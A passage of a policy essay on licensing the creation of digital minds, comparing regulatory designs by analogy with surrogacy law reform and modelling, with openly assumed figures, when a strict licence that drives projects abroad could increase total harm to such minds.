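Under a scheme like the one proposed for Australian surrogacy, the company would have to register and get approval before creating anything abroad. Saad lists some inexpensive measures that a licence might require and that would also suit an approval: a way for a mind to leave an interaction, preservation of its weights, and interviews about its welfare.

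The authority would need to offer something in return. The ALRC's *Surrogacy Discussion Paper* (2025) proposed automatic parenthood only for approved domestic arrangements. Everyone else, including all who went abroad, would have to ask a court to recognise them as parents, which the ALRC thought would strongly encourage people to use the approved route.

Digital minds with prior approval could enter the home state automatically, while officials examined the rest individually. If one examination took an official a full day, 10,000 would take that official about 45 years. Officials could examine a sample instead, but a company that expected to return would still have good reason to register first.

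This case is easy because the company expects to bring its minds home. Registration would not catch a company that never meant to bring its minds in, or one that treated them so badly that nobody would approve it. Officials would learn about foreign projects mostly from the companies themselves, although they could compare the register with domestic sales.

A company that failed to register would pay a fine, but its minds could still seek recognition, which weakens the company's incentive to register. The ALRC accepted the same weakness for the sake of the children.

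### A treaty

If the host state joined a treaty, the company would need a licence there too. This is the only design in which officials who can enter the data centre must also inspect it. They could do so on the day the minds started running, and a local court could punish the company without evidence from abroad.

The company could move to a third country, or to the most lenient member. EU states share one AI Act, but national authorities run their own regulatory sandboxes, schemes for testing AI under supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) expects some developers to pick the sandboxes that look least strict. Members of a treaty on digital minds would probably differ much more.

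Some possible hosts are already moving in the opposite direction. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 American states where, since 2022, legislators have introduced bills against legal status for AI. The failed Hague surrogacy talks show that governments can spend years on a draft without starting negotiations.

### The six designs compared

| Design | What it catches | What escapes | Who must detect it | Who bears the penalty |
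|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home territory | Minds started at home, including the 10,000 if they arrive | Two years of creation and work abroad | Home inspectors | The company, but only when it asks to bring them in |
| Follows the creator | Resident companies and their subsidiaries | Companies that emigrate, and foreign rivals | Home investigators, helped by staff and insurers | The company, and the minds if it goes bankrupt |
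| Compute suppliers | Known companies that depend on controlled chips | Companies nobody has identified | Cloud providers and whoever issues the keys | Mainly the minds, which stop |
| Entry and market access | The work of 6,000 minds, and all 10,000 at entry | 4,000 minds that work for other countries | Market regulators and border officials | The company, and any minds it switches off |
| Registration | Companies that want recognition later | Companies that never register | Mostly the companies themselves | The company, through a fine |
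| Treaty | Creation in any member state | Creation in other states or under a lax member | Officials in the host state | The company, in the host's courts |

For this company, the home state's most promising option on its own is to combine registration with conditions on entry and sales. The company wants home customers and, later, admission, and the state can require registration for both. An offence that applied abroad would add the threat of prosecution if the company lied. The combination would not affect a company that sold all its work elsewhere and never wanted to come back.

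### When a strict licence does more harm than none

A licence that drives some projects abroad could leave digital minds worse off in total. Whether it does depends on how many projects leave and how much worse conditions are where they go. The numbers here are assumed, because nobody has measured them.

Let the harm to each mind be 1 if there is no licence. Under a strict licence it falls to 0.2, and for minds that developers create abroad to escape the licence it rises to 3. Suppose all projects are the same size and the licence makes 30% of them stop. If a share *m* moves abroad, the remaining 0.7 − *m* stays under the licence:

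*Total harm = 0.2 × (0.7 − m) + 3 × m = 0.14 + 2.8m*

*With 20% abroad: 0.14 + 0.56 = 0.70*

*With 40% abroad: 0.14 + 1.12 = 1.26*

Without a licence the total is 1, so the strict licence reduces harm by 30% in the first case and increases it by 26% in the second. To find the break-even, set the total equal to 1:

*m = (1 − 0.14) ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.31*

If more than about 31% of projects move abroad, minds would have been better off without the licence.

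The most doubtful assumption is that a mind would suffer three times as much in the host state as it would at home without a licence. In the invented case, the same engineers run the same software for the same customers, so it isn't obvious why the harm should differ. It might if the host had no journalists or employees likely to expose abuse, or if the projects that left were the cruellest ones. In the table, this number changes and the others stay the same.

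| Harm per mind abroad | Share moving abroad at which the licence does more harm than none |
|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 2 | More than 48% |
| 3 | More than 31% |
| 6 | More than 15% |

The last row also covers a project that doubles its number of minds when it moves, with harm of 3 to each. In the first row, minds abroad are no worse off than unlicensed minds at home, so the licence cannot do more harm than having no licence. Even if every project that didn't stop went abroad, the total harm would be only 0.7, compared with 1 without a licence. On these assumptions, a strict licence can backfire only if minds abroad suffer more than about 1.43 times (1 ÷ 0.7) as much as they would at home without a licence.

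The 31% break-even is a share of all the original projects, whereas the Australian surrogacy figures leave out people who gave up. Leaving out the 30% of projects that stop, the break-even is 44%, which is below the Australian leakage of 71% to 82%. At 74% leakage, about 52% of the original projects would be abroad and total harm would be 1.59. A licence for digital minds might leak much less, since a company can often use ordinary software instead of a mind. But a state that expected developers to behave like Australian intended parents, and expected conditions abroad to be that bad, should not adopt a strict licence of this kind.

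The formula counts only harm, so it leaves out any good lives the licence prevents and any objection to creating minds at all, even happy ones.

### "Leakage makes licensing pointless"

Companies that oppose regulation often warn that it will send business elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI has warned of "regulatory arbitrage" driving AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper disputes this and argues that the lawlessness of Chinese AI development is largely a myth.

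The warning has some merit, because digital businesses can move cheaply. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether companies that sold digital tokens to raise money turned to Europe after American regulators signalled stricter enforcement in July 2017. Buyers anywhere could take part online, so a company could change the location of a sale at little cost. Starting digital minds on rented servers is more like this than like surrogacy.

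But a licence can be worth having even if some projects move abroad to avoid it. In the example, a fifth of them do, and the licence still cuts harm by 30%. Saad thinks prevention doesn't require a ban. In his view, people dismiss it too quickly because they assume that it does, perhaps even a universal one, and that such a ban is unachievable. A local or imperfect measure could greatly reduce the number of minds that people create and mistreat, just as a vaccine is valuable even if it doesn't prevent every case of a disease. He would prioritise the systems most likely to be minds and those at risk of the worst treatment.

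Several of his measures don't involve refusing anyone permission. Developers would have to submit each new model for evaluation before release. A model with few indicators of moral status could then go straight to customers, while one with more would need further tests and eventually a licence. A company in a hurry might therefore choose a design with few indicators. Companies could also adopt a rule that when two designs look equally good, staff pick the one less likely to be a mind.

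This would cause little leakage if developers could avoid the indicators without giving up much. Saad suggests, only as a possibility, that they could. He compares the decision to choosing cement for a skyscraper, where a faster-setting cement makes no difference if the builders are waiting for inspectors anyway. Similarly, an AI system that learns continually may be more likely to merit moral consideration than one that consults stored notes, but the system with notes might serve customers just as well.

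Saad also mentions subsidies for systems that lack the indicators. In the invented case, a subsidy of $850 for each ordinary system the company ran at home would cancel its $8.5 million gain from going abroad. The government would have to pay the same rate to companies that never considered leaving, which could make the subsidy very expensive.

So leakage doesn't make licensing pointless. The more serious worry, from the calculation, is that a strict licence could cause enough leakage to make things worse.

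### "A looser licence defeats its purpose"

If too many developers leave, the obvious answer is to make the licence easier to get, but critics can object that the state would be giving up its standards to keep companies it should be glad to lose. British MPs raised a similar concern about surrogacy in 2026, when they debated a petition with more than 113,000 signatures. According to Mondaq's *Surrogacy Law Reform*, some feared that making intended parents the legal parents from birth would weaken protection for surrogates and children.

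A procedure can be made easier without weakening its safeguards. The Law Commission's plan would keep the screening, counselling and legal advice but move much of the scrutiny to before conception. The ALRC's discussion paper proposed public subsidies for fertility treatment in approved surrogacy arrangements, which would make domestic surrogacy cheaper without removing any safeguard. A licensing authority for digital minds could likewise pay for the welfare evaluations itself.

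Sometimes a state would have to lower its standards as well, and the formula shows when that might be worthwhile. Suppose a looser licence doubles the harm per mind at home to 0.4, and only 10% of projects stop:

*If 10% move abroad: 0.4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.62*

*If 15% move abroad: 0.4 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.75*

The strict licence scored 0.70 with 20% of developers going abroad. The looser one scores higher if it halves the number that leave, but lower if it reduces that number by only a quarter. A government would have to guess which would happen, and developers have an incentive to exaggerate how many would leave.

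The objection succeeds for people who want to prevent digital minds altogether, since 70% of projects go ahead somewhere under the strict licence and 90% under the looser one. Saad's tiers would let the authority compromise in part by relaxing the rules for systems unlikely to be minds and keeping them strict for the rest. Developers would then try to keep their systems just below the threshold for the strict rules.

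A loose licence may also be hard to tighten later. *Digital minds governance*, a summary of interviews with experts, raises the possibility that early policies will lock in arrangements that are difficult to reverse, although it also considers the opposite, that larger historical processes will far outweigh their effects. A government could guard against lock-in by making the looser terms expire on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew them. Companies that had built their business on those terms would then have to lobby for renewal in public.
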